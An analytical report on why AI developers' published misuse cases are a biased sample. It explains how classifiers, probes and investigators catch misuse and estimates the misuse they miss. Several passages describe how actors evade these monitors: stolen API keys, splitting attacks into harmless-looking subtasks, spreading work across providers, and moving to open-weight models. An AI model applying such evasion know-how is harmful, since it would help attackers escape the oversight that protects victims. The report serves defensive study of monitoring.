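# What caught AI misuse cases leave out, and how to estimate the misuse that was missed

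## What caught AI misuse cases are and which cases are missing

To misuse an AI model is to deliberately use it for harm that its developer's rules forbid, such as hacking, fraud or covert propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money not to leak it, used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up their break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a network that very likely worked from Cambodia used ChatGPT to pose as a dating agency and take money from young men in Indonesia. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operators who were trying to weaken support for Ukraine in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

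The public knows about these efforts because the developers looked for misuse on their own services and published part of what they found. Google does the same, most recently in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In this report, a *caught case* is a misuse effort that the developer's monitoring or investigators found and confirmed. Caught cases are detailed, first-hand evidence of how people misuse AI, but they are a skewed sample because an actor who hides carefully is less likely to be caught.

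### How developers look for misuse

A popular model handles too many conversations for staff to read them all, so software screens them first. The usual tool is a *classifier*, a model that judges whether a conversation contains a given kind of violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), each a version of Claude set to detect a different harm. When a classifier detects a violation, the system can add instructions that steer the model away from the harmful answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Users who repeatedly violate the rules can lose their accounts.

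Checking every conversation with a second large model can double the cost of running the first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper detector that Google DeepMind now uses on its Gemini models. It uses a *probe*, a very small classifier that scores each input from the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Inputs with low scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and a large model checks those in between. Sending about 8% of inputs to the large model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the large model alone, though the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends dividing the work this way.

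The probes that make this first cut do worse on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Kramár and colleagues' improvements did little against testers who adapted their attacks to the defence. The developer also has to choose the score at which a probe raises an alarm. The Google DeepMind team gave most weight to avoiding false alarms on harmless traffic, because a hacker's request often looks like one from a security professional or any other programmer. That is reasonable for a product with many honest users, but it means the developer knowingly lets some misuse through.

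Other misuse does not show in any single conversation. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese app studio had Claude play thousands of invented people on dating apps that advertised their members as human. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the money behind it. To find misuse that only shows across many conversations, Anthropic uses *hierarchical summarization*, in which software summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to show what an account is doing overall. Staff review the users this flags and act if they confirm a violation, according to Anthropic's account of monitoring "computer use", the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A separate tool groups conversations by topic, which shows what people use the model for without anyone reading each exchange.

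Next is human investigation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls a "safety net" for harms that the standard detection missed. Investigators look for odd spikes in an account's activity, compare it with security firms' published findings, and watch the forums where criminals talk. Some leads come from outside. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda effort run through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

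After investigators confirm a case, they identify who is behind it, if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They may then share what they know with governments and other companies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page adds another step, using the findings to build better classifiers. Google describes a similar process for Gemini, with classifiers, protections inside the model and the disabling of malicious accounts. Improving detectors from past cases is worth doing, but it only improves detection of misuse that resembles those cases.

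### Accounts, actors and operations

An *account* is one login or one key through which software connects to the model. An *actor* is the person or group behind the misuse. An *operation* is one actor's connected misuse effort, however many accounts it involves. All counts from here on are of operations.

Counting misuse by account gives a quite different picture from counting it by operation. Among the cases that Anthropic published in 2026, a single actor in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites from one account. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's answers and train their own models on them. These three operations used at least 3,530 accounts in total, and over 99% of them belonged to the Alibaba operation, so a statistic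 about the "typical" account would describe only that operation.

Counting each banned account as one operation can also produce an undercount. Anthropic traced a grant application for poxvirus research to an account belonging to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning that account may have cut off one operation or several, along with some customers who only wanted cheap access.

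Published figures rarely show how many actors or operations were behind the accounts. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts the Russian operators held, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and described them as 832 actors. If some of those actors held several accounts, a finding such as "69% of actors" is actually a percentage of accounts. The largest figure, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), is 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026. That total covers every kind of rule-breaking, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, and cannot be converted into a number of operations.

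A developer may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Catching an operation does not always end it, either. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a covert research platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days.

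### Catch rate, prevalence, false positives and selection bias

The *catch rate*, called recall or sensitivity in the technical literature, is the probability that an operation of a given kind is caught. It is defined for each kind of operation because a developer may catch most crude scams and hardly any patient espionage, and a single overall rate would hide that difference.

*Prevalence* is the share of all traffic, accounts or operations that is misuse, whether or not anyone catches it. A prevalence figure means little unless its author says which of the three it measures, because one bad account in a thousand could produce a tiny fraction of the traffic or a large part of it.

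A *false positive* is legitimate use wrongly counted as misuse. A classifier that Anthropic deployed to detect conversations about nuclear weapons flagged people who were discussing the news, and the mistake became clear only when hierarchical summarization put the flagged conversations side by side. Some bans are also mistaken. In the half-year of the 11.4 million bans, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. These figures don't show how many of the other bans were mistaken, since most users never appealed. Some had no grounds to appeal, and some honest users presumably just opened another account or left.

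*Selection bias* is the error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases that exist. It occurs here when monitoring catches some kinds of operation at a lower rate than others. Missing many cases does not by itself cause it. If monitoring caught a random half of all operations, the caught half would be representative, and anyone who knew the catch rate could estimate the total for each kind by doubling its count.

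### Skill is one thing and concealment another

The published cases do not support the idea that only stupid actors get caught. *Technical skill* is an actor's competence at the harmful task itself, such as hacking. *Concealment* is the care an actor takes not to be noticed or identified. Many actors have a lot of one and little of the other.

One ShinyHunters affiliate built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The same person left the address of one of their own servers exposed, along with working credentials. Propagandists at three Iranian state institutions disguised where they were connecting from, then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Workers in the Cambodian scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI called the Russians' fake think-tank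 the most complex front of its kind that it had disrupted in two and a half years. But Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russians' habit of having AI write the paperwork "helped get them caught".

The reverse combination, a clumsy hacker who hides well, is harder to illustrate because such people would rarely appear among caught cases, even if they were common.

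Guru and colleagues do treat the two as separate factors when they score how dangerous an actor is. They found that 84.4% of their actors used AI for "defense evasion", a term from a standard catalogue of hacking techniques that refers mostly to hiding malicious code from the *victim's* security software. Someone can be very good at that without trying to hide from the company whose model is writing the code. The 84.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how many actors hid from the AI developer, which is the kind of concealment that affects who ends up among the caught cases.

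### A thousand operations

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 operations run on a developer's service in a year, 900 of them poorly concealed and 100 well concealed. If monitoring catches 50% of the first group and 5% of the second, it catches 450 poorly concealed operations and 5 well concealed ones.

| | All operations | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly concealed | 900 | 450 | 450 |
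| Well concealed | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 455 | 545 |
| Well-concealed share | 10% | 1.1% | 17% |

Well-concealed operations make up one in ten of all operations and about one in six of those still running undetected, but only one in 91 of the 455 caught cases. An analyst who has only the caught cases might reasonably conclude that such operations are very rare. Most of the missed operations (450 of 545) are poorly concealed ones that escaped detection by luck.

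Reading the 455 files more closely would not correct the analyst's mistake. Suppose instead that there were 500 well-concealed operations and monitoring caught 1% of them. It would again catch 5, alongside the same 450 poorly concealed ones, and the list of caught cases could look the same. But well-concealed operations would now be 36% of all operations. The analyst needs the catch rates to tell these two scenarios apart, and must get them from a source other than the list.

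### Why the missing cases matter

People use caught cases to decide who misuses AI. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the short version of the study of 832 banned accounts, concludes that AI can now carry out advanced techniques for less sophisticated actors. Help Net Security reported on the accounts under the headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). The evidence supports the claim that this happens, but it does not show what share of the hackers who use AI are unskilled. The study included an account only if Anthropic caught it and had enough detail about its activity to classify the techniques, and either condition could favour one sort of hacker over another.

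People also use caught cases to make claims about how much misuse there is and where it is heading. Guru and colleagues found that the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain part of the rise, but they take actors' growing use of AI inside networks they have already broken into as a sign that behaviour changed too. It is hard to say how much each contributed. In the thousand-operation example, a new detector that raised the catch rate for well-concealed operations from 5% to 20% would quadruple the published count, from 5 to 20, even if nothing else had changed that year.

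The hardest thing to judge is whether safeguards work. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most heavily protected models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its 2026 cases cover. The safeguards may have turned attackers away, and some direct evidence supports this explanation. Anthropic watched staff of the Chinese AI company Zhipu give up on extracting Fable's hacking abilities and move to models they thought were less well guarded. But the remaining attackers may instead have become harder to spot. A developer whose catch rate fell by half would have fewer cases to publish, which would look like progress to outsiders.

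## Tracing how a case gets into the published record

The public reads about an operation only if the actor uses a model that a developer monitors, the developer can tie the activity to that actor, something raises an alarm, someone investigates and confirms the misuse, and the developer decides to publish. Each step excludes some operations, rarely at random.

Small differences in the chance of passing each step produce large differences in what gets published, because the chances multiply. Suppose a crude scam has an 80% chance of passing each of five steps and a careful spying operation has a 40% chance. About 33% of the scams would reach the public but only 1% of the spying operations, so a twofold gap at each step would become a 32-fold gap in the published record. In practice, the steps don't all favour the same actors, and those that monitoring tends to miss are often more likely to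 have their cases published once caught.

### Actors who stay off monitored models

Developers can monitor only their own services. An actor can download an *open-weight* model, one whose maker lets anyone copy and run it, and use it on private machines where no developer sees the conversations.

A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic saw how the consultant built the platform but not how anyone used it. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards and uses a model running on local machines to write dossiers on phone users. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended the engineering work, but the platform kept running.

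OpenAI similarly saw only a small part of the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister. The campaign belonged to a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", which had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and used locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of the programme because one user asked ChatGPT to polish the status reports, and might otherwise have had no case to report.

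How many actors leave monitored services depends on what they gain by staying. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a 2026 commentary, attackers will probably leave if open-weight models become about as cost-effective as monitored ones, if safeguards make the monitored ones too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer or building better software around it.

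Still, some actors keep using US companies' models when they seem to have good reason to switch. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that disguised their location to use ChatGPT when they could have used Chinese models at home. OpenAI could not say why. Other actors want the strongest model they can get. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

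The actors most likely to drop out of the record at this stage are those with their own hardware and technical staff, such as some intelligence agencies, and those whose task is easy enough for an ordinary model, such as anyone who wants to generate a thousand angry comments about a politician.

Whether these operations count as "missed" depends on the question. An operation that runs entirely on DeepSeek is irrelevant to how well Anthropic polices Claude, but it matters a great deal for understanding how criminals and governments misuse AI. No improvement in Anthropic's monitoring will find it.

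### Activity that points to the wrong person

Some actors use a monitored model under someone else's name. Companies use a secret key to connect their software to a model, and anyone who steals it can send requests that appear to come from the company. Anthropic lists this disguise as one of three things criminals gain from a stolen key, along with free computing and something to sell.

A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, with requests that blended into the traffic of the keys' rightful owners. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly political parties, media and related groups, and broke into at least 14 of them. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, the extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic caught both operations, but stolen keys weaken one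 of the better detection methods, which is to summarize everything an account does. That method works less well when a thief's requests are mixed in with those of a company's whole customer base than when one person is behind the account.

An actor can also spread an operation over several developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding actors who did this. A propaganda operation that probably came from Russia had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' models. A request for a video prompt looks innocent on its own. The Bangladeshi fake-news producer, who wrote headlines with Claude, probably took the accompanying image prompts elsewhere too.

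Developers can link their separate cases to the same actor only if they share what they find. After Anthropic published an account of an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI used it to recognize the actor as one it had disrupted the year before. Without that account, anyone adding up the two companies' cases would have counted one actor as two.

### Why alarms favour blatant cases

If an operation runs on a monitored model under its own accounts, someone still has to notice it. OpenAI says that a "meaningful share" of threat activity consists of requests that could be either innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. A detector sensitive enough to flag these would also flag many honest users, and the rarer misuse is, the larger the share of flagged users who would be honest.

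Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much worse. They studied AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, and detectors meant to notice when instructions planted in something like an email have turned an agent against its user. Catching an account holder who misuses a model is a different problem, so their error rates don't apply to it, but their arithmetic does because it holds for any search for something rare.

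The researchers checked eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The share in real traffic is presumably far lower, so they calculated what would happen if only 2% of sessions were hijacked. One of their detectors looked good by the usual measure, scoring a hijacked session higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. At its alarm setting, it flagged 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of harmless ones.

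In 1,000 sessions, 20 would be hijacked. The detector would flag about 15 of them, along with 188 harmless sessions. The share of alerts that are correct, called *precision*, would be just 7.6%. In general,

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is prevalence, r is the share of bad sessions flagged and f is the share of harmless sessions flagged. When p is small, the harmless sessions dominate the bottom of the fraction even if f is modest. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same detector's precision falls to 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for each correct one.

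Harmless sessions that resemble attacks lower precision further. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the look-alikes. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were look-alikes. A developer looking for hackers will find many look-alikes in the sessions of security professionals.

A better detector helps, but most of its alerts can still be false when hijacking is rare. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a monitor that asks a large model (Claude Sonnet 5.5 in one version) whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On one set of test sessions, it flagged 88% of the hijacked sessions and 4% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, two in three of its alerts would still be false. On another set, about 19 in 20 would be.

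Suppose 100 operations each use one account on a service with 100,000 accounts. Half the operations are blatant and half are discreet. The developer can choose between two alarm settings, and the staff have time to review 150 alerts. All these numbers are invented.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant operations flagged (of 50) | 45 | 35 |
| Discreet operations flagged (of 50) | 30 | 2 |
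| Harmless accounts flagged (of 99,900) | 4,995 | 100 |
| Total alerts | 5,070 | 137 |

With the sensitive setting, the staff could review only 3% of the alerts, and if they chose those at random, they would find about two operations. With the strict setting, they could review every alert and would find 37. A sensible manager would therefore choose the strict setting. Of the 37 operations caught, 35 would be blatant, even though half of all the operations were discreet.

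Developers can ease this constraint by having a large model sort the alerts before people see them, as Google DeepMind does with Gemini. OpenAI says it looks at an actor's pattern of behaviour rather than single exchanges, which should help with requests that look innocent one at a time. Both measures let a developer lower the alert threshold without adding staff. But unless the sorting is nearly error-free, some discreet operations will still fall below the threshold.

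### From alarm to confirmed case

After an alarm, a company may ban an account without finding out what operation it belonged to. Confirming an operation takes longer because investigators have to connect its accounts and work out what the actor was doing. Anthropic spent ten days mapping one Chinese espionage operation, even with Claude helping to analyse the data.

Investigating a case is easier if others have already described the actor. OpenAI connected a group of Korean-language accounts to a known hacking campaign through overlaps with a report by the security firm Trellix. Anthropic found that one customer's surveillance software closely matched a product in a leaked brochure that journalists had written about in 2023. Anthropic also found the French advertising agency's fake news sites through its existing investigations of influence operations in the region. Investigators learn of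 some cases from outside tips, without any alarm.

All this favours familiar actors and places investigators already watch. A new group in a country few researchers study could lose its accounts to an automatic ban and never appear as a case. The developer would have stopped some misuse, perhaps without knowing that an organized operation was behind it.

### How Anthropic chose the 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 hacking accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. The researchers then left out banned accounts with too little detail to classify, and do not say how many there were.

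Requiring detail probably excluded both beginners whom Anthropic banned after one crude request and experts who used Claude for only one small part of a larger attack, because neither would have left much to classify. People who did a lot of their hacking through Claude were the most likely to be included.

For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of hacking techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They also gave each actor an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how large the observed or potential impact is.

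Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted someone who built working malware to score well above zero even if nobody had found a victim. The resulting score measures how much attention a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Technical skill, which security teams often use to judge attackers, was a poor guide to this kind of risk. Skill is part of the risk score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08). The number of techniques an actor used had a similar correlation, 0.27. The riskiest actors stood out for using AI inside networks they had already broken into, especially to move from one machine to another.

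The 0.28 correlation between skill and danger is good evidence about the 832 accounts but much weaker evidence about everyone who uses AI for hacking, because the way accounts were selected could have raised or lowered it. If actors who are both skilled and dangerous tend to escape detection, the dataset lacks the people who would have made the correlation stronger. But if Anthropic notices skilled actors mainly when they do something drastic, the dataset lacks skilled people doing minor harm, and the true correlation is weaker than 0.28. The score also draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so activity they overlook is less likely to get an account into the data, and may score too low if the account gets in some other way.

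### Cases chosen for publication

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists 37 of the report's numbered groups and omits at least two, so the report describes about 40 groups over nine months. Anthropic banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026 alone. Most of those accounts had presumably done nothing worth a case study, but even the 832 accounts in the hacking study far outnumber the published groups.

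OpenAI has also published few cases. It disrupted and reported over 40 networks in the about 20 months to October 2025. In that month's report, OpenAI used cases of malware, phishing, scams, surveillance and propaganda to show trends. It found that actors were mostly adding AI to work they already did and that its models had given hackers no new abilities. The February 2026 report covered similar topics and explained how romance scams usually work before describing an unusual one.

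The June 2026 report covered only the two Chinese groups, who had posted about American data centres, tariffs and technology. Their posts got almost no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of six categories of impact. It published the cases for what they revealed about Chinese operators' intentions. Accounts connected to one of the groups had also spread false claims about OpenAI. Someone counting Chinese influence operations would add two without knowing how many equally obscure ones, on less topical subjects, OpenAI had left out.

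These choices affect the picture of how people misuse AI. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in 2026, AI carried out or coordinated attacks, whereas the hackers that OpenAI described in 2025 mostly wanted help with code and phishing emails. Some of this difference may arise because models improved a great deal in the year between the reports and because the two companies' products attract different users. But a company that picks its most novel cases will also tend to make misuse look more dramatic than one that includes routine scams.

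Publication can reverse the bias that detection introduces. In the example of a thousand operations, monitoring caught 450 poorly concealed operations and 5 well concealed ones. Suppose the developer finds the well concealed ones more interesting and publishes all 5, plus 15 of the others. Well concealed operations would then make up 25% of the published cases, compared with 1.1% of the caught cases and 10% of all operations. The published record would therefore over-represent a group that the caught cases under-represent. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

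Cybersecurity firms have published threat reports for much longer than AI developers have, and Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay's *A tale of two cybers* examines what those firms leave out. The researchers collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Because the firms use free reports to advertise paid services, the researchers expected them to favour unusual methods, prominent victims and notorious attackers. They also expected the firms to pay less attention to activists, journalists and charities, who can rarely afford those services.

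Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society groups, and only 22 (4%) made them the main subject. When the firms named a state behind an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 88% of cases. The independent centres' reports attributed more of these attacks to other governments, including Ethiopia and Mexico, than to those three.

The 13% alone doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all targeted hacking is aimed at civil society. The researchers also acknowledge that the independent centres are biased too, since they look for attacks on civil society. Following a single attacker is a stronger test. In one phishing campaign linked to APT28, a Russian military hacking group, civil society made up 21% of the targets, nearly as many as governments. A security firm put the share at 36% in another APT28 campaign. Yet of 57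 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society at all and 2 gave it priority. The hackers' choice of targets can't easily explain that gap.

AI developers' reports do not show the same neglect. Anthropic devotes a whole part of its 2026 report to surveillance, much of it aimed at dissidents and religious or ethnic minorities. But AI developers also have commercial and political interests, and unusual methods and notorious attackers interest readers whoever publishes them. Maschmeyer and colleagues give someone judging AI misuse a reason to ask what each publisher gains from its choice of cases, but not a correction that can be applied to AI developers' reports.

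### Do developers catch only clumsy actors?

Government-backed spies appear repeatedly in the published cases, so developers don't catch only amateurs. But we can't infer from the spies' government backing how well they were hiding.

The best-known case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (for "Generative Threat Group") and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful. Its operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in.

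The group tried to hide what it was doing. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked acceptable one at a time. This worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but then, Anthropic says, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". At its peak, the group's system carried out several operations per second.

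So GTG-1002 disguised its purpose quite well but did little to hide how much it was doing. The group used AI to reach that volume, since it let a few people attack many targets at once. Readers can't judge from the report whether the group hid its identity well, because Anthropic gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

The group's hacking techniques would not have made it stand out. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors used a comparable number, and several low-risk actors used more. It relied mostly on free, widely available tools. Its strength was the software that linked those tools to Claude and kept the attacks going with little supervision.

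A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, was more skilled at hiding from its victims. Its AI agents checked whether security software had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. But the group gave Anthropic a lot of activity to notice. It targeted more than 20 organisations and used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention, though heavy use is a plausible explanation.

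Other state-linked actors were careless. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, as computing students at a university in Hunan, and knew that one was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The group also ran AI agents around the clock, which made it conspicuous. OpenAI banned a group whose targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities and judged its programming "technically competent but unsophisticated". Someone had reportedly also used the email address behind one of the group's ChatGPT accounts to send phishing messages.

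These four groups show that skilled or state-backed actors can still end up in the record. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that developers mostly catch actors who expose themselves through carelessness or sheer volume, because none is a clear example of a small, patient operation that hid both its identity and its purpose and was still caught. Such operations may be rare, or monitoring may miss them. Developers may also catch some and not report them, since explaining how they were caught would help the next group hide.

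Anthropic responded to GTG-1002 by starting work on early detection of autonomous attacks. That should make large automated operations easier to catch, but it will probably help much less in catching a spy who asks Claude a few ordinary-looking questions a week. Large, busy operations could therefore make up an even greater share of future caught cases.

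## Calculating how far the caught cases can mislead

If a developer catches one kind of operation more readily than another, its caught cases contain the two kinds in the wrong proportion, and a short formula gives the size of the error. Suppose a service has N₁ well-concealed operations and N₂ poorly concealed ones, with catch rates c₁ and c₂. On average, the developer catches N₁ × c₁ of the well-concealed operations and N₂ × c₂ of the poorly concealed ones. Dividing one product by the other gives

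(N₁ × c₁) / (N₂ × c₂) = (N₁ / N₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

In words, the odds of one kind of operation among caught cases equal its odds among all operations times the ratio of the two catch rates. "Odds" here means the number of operations of one kind for each operation of the other. In the example of a thousand operations, 100 were well concealed and 900 were not, so the odds of a well-concealed operation were 1 to 9. The catch rates were 5% and 50%, a ratio of one tenth, so the odds among caught cases were 1 to 90.

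Only the ratio between catch rates affects how far the mix of caught cases differs from the true mix. If a developer catches 90% of crude scams and 30% of patient spying, it will have a great many cases, but they will understate the odds of spying relative to scams by a factor of three.

Readers seldom know the ratio of the catch rates, but they can calculate how extreme it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose one in ten caught cases is well concealed. Well-concealed operations would be the majority of all operations only if their catch rate were less than a ninth of the others'. A reader who finds a gap that large implausible can still conclude that most operations are poorly concealed.

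A gap that large is plausible for some kinds of misuse. In discussing biological misuse, Anthropic says that actors who are open about their malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because more sophisticated actors ask for help in ways that look beneficial. A classifier might catch nearly all malicious requests that mention a weapon but almost none that read like vaccine research.

### Why more cases don't settle the question

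The number of caught cases is the number of operations multiplied by the catch rate. Both are unknown, so the 455 cases in the example fit many populations besides the two already described. In each row below, the developer would catch five well-concealed cases a year on average, alongside the same 450 poorly concealed ones.

| Well-concealed operations | Their catch rate | Average number caught | Share of all operations |
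|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 10% |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 85% |

There must have been at least as many operations as the developer caught. But ten more years of cases would only make the average of five caught a year more certain, and every row is consistent with that average.

Unequal catch rates can also distort the relationship between two traits. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang, 2016) describes one situation in which the direction of the error is predictable. If each trait raises the chance of selection, and having both raises it by no more than the two separate effects combined, then the odds ratio between the traits in the selected group is no higher than the true odds ratio.

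Suppose the catch rate is 10% for actors who are neither skilled nor dangerous, 20% for those who are only skilled, 40% for those who are only dangerous and 50% for those who are both. The odds ratio between skill and danger among caught actors is then the true odds ratio multiplied by (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.4), or 0.625. Even if skill and danger were unrelated in the whole population, the skilled actors who were caught would be dangerous less often than the unskilled ones who were caught.

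If Jiang's conditions held for the 832 banned accounts, the weak correlation between skill and danger among them would probably understate the true correlation. But the conditions fail if skilled actors hide better, because skill would then make an account less likely to be caught while danger made it more likely.

### The rise in risk among Anthropic's banned accounts

The same formula applies to trends. For example, Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% to 56.1% between the two halves of their study. The odds therefore rose from 0.50 to 1.28, or about 2.5-fold.

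The whole rise could therefore have happened without any change in who was misusing Claude. It would take a 2.5-fold increase in the catch rate of the riskier accounts relative to that of the low-risk ones. For example, Anthropic might have caught 10% of both groups in the first half, then 25% of the riskier accounts and still 10% of the others in the second. (For this dataset, "caught" has to mean that Anthropic both banned the account and had enough detail to classify it.)

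Detection could also explain only part of the rise, or could have hidden some of it:

| Catch rate of riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones | Change in the true odds that would complete the trend |
|---|---|
| Rose 2.5-fold | None |
| Rose 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold rise |
| Stayed the same | 2.5-fold rise |
| Fell by half | 5-fold rise |

The last row would apply if the most dangerous actors had learned to hide better during the year.

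Guru and colleagues acknowledge that detection may have improved, but they think behaviour changed too, based on the techniques they counted. Between the two halves, a technique for finding the user accounts on a network became 8.9% more frequent and automated data theft 6.2% more frequent. Developing malware and other attack capabilities became 12% less frequent, and phishing 8.6% less frequent. The researchers also saw more people of low or middling skill using Claude during live attacks.

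This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from the same 832 accounts. Work inside victims' networks distinguished the riskiest actors. If Anthropic's detectors got better at noticing that work, Anthropic would have banned more of the people doing it, which would have shifted both the techniques and the risk scores. Better classifiers could also have raised the scores of accounts that Anthropic would have banned anyway, because the classifiers feed into the scores.

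The accounts otherwise looked much the same in both halves. The median account used 16 techniques in each half, and the most common techniques hardly changed. A big change in either whom Anthropic was catching or who was misusing Claude would probably have shown up in these figures.

Some of the rise is probably real. AI models became much better at carrying out attacks during that year, which gave hackers a reason to use them for more than preparation. A 2.5-fold change in relative detection would also be large for six months. It is possible, though, because Anthropic started work on detecting autonomous attacks after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which it made public in November 2025, during the second half of the study. The figures are decent evidence that riskier use grew, but they can't reliably show by how much.

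Next year's comparison will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to cover the warning signs the study identified. These changes are sensible, but they will tend to raise the share of risky accounts among future bans even if hackers behave the same way. Anthropic could avoid this problem by running the same detector on both years' traffic and comparing the results.

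### Long operations are easier to catch

A catch rate also depends on how long an operation runs. Suppose an operation faces the same chance d of detection every day. The chance that it gets through one day is 1 − d, and the chance that the developer catches it within T days is

1 − (1 − d)^T

A crude operation with a 10% daily chance of detection that finishes in four days has a 34% chance of being caught. A careful one with a 2% daily chance that runs for a month has a 45% chance. The careful operation is one-fifth as likely to be detected on any given day, but it is more likely to be caught overall because it runs longer.

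The running times in Anthropic's September 2026 report vary enough for this to matter. The table applies an invented 2% daily chance to three of them.

| | Approximate running time | Chance of detection at 2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on about thirty AI companies by a Russian-speaking criminal | 4 days | 8% |
| ShinyHunters affiliates' use of one stolen key | 3 weeks | 35% |
| French-speaking hacktivist's campaign on stolen keys | 1 month | 45% |

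To match the hacktivist's 45%, the four-day attacks would need a daily chance of being caught of about 14%. Their chance may well have been that high, since attacking thirty companies in four days creates a lot of suspicious activity. The criminal had also broken into other companies earlier, so the whole operation lasted longer than four days.

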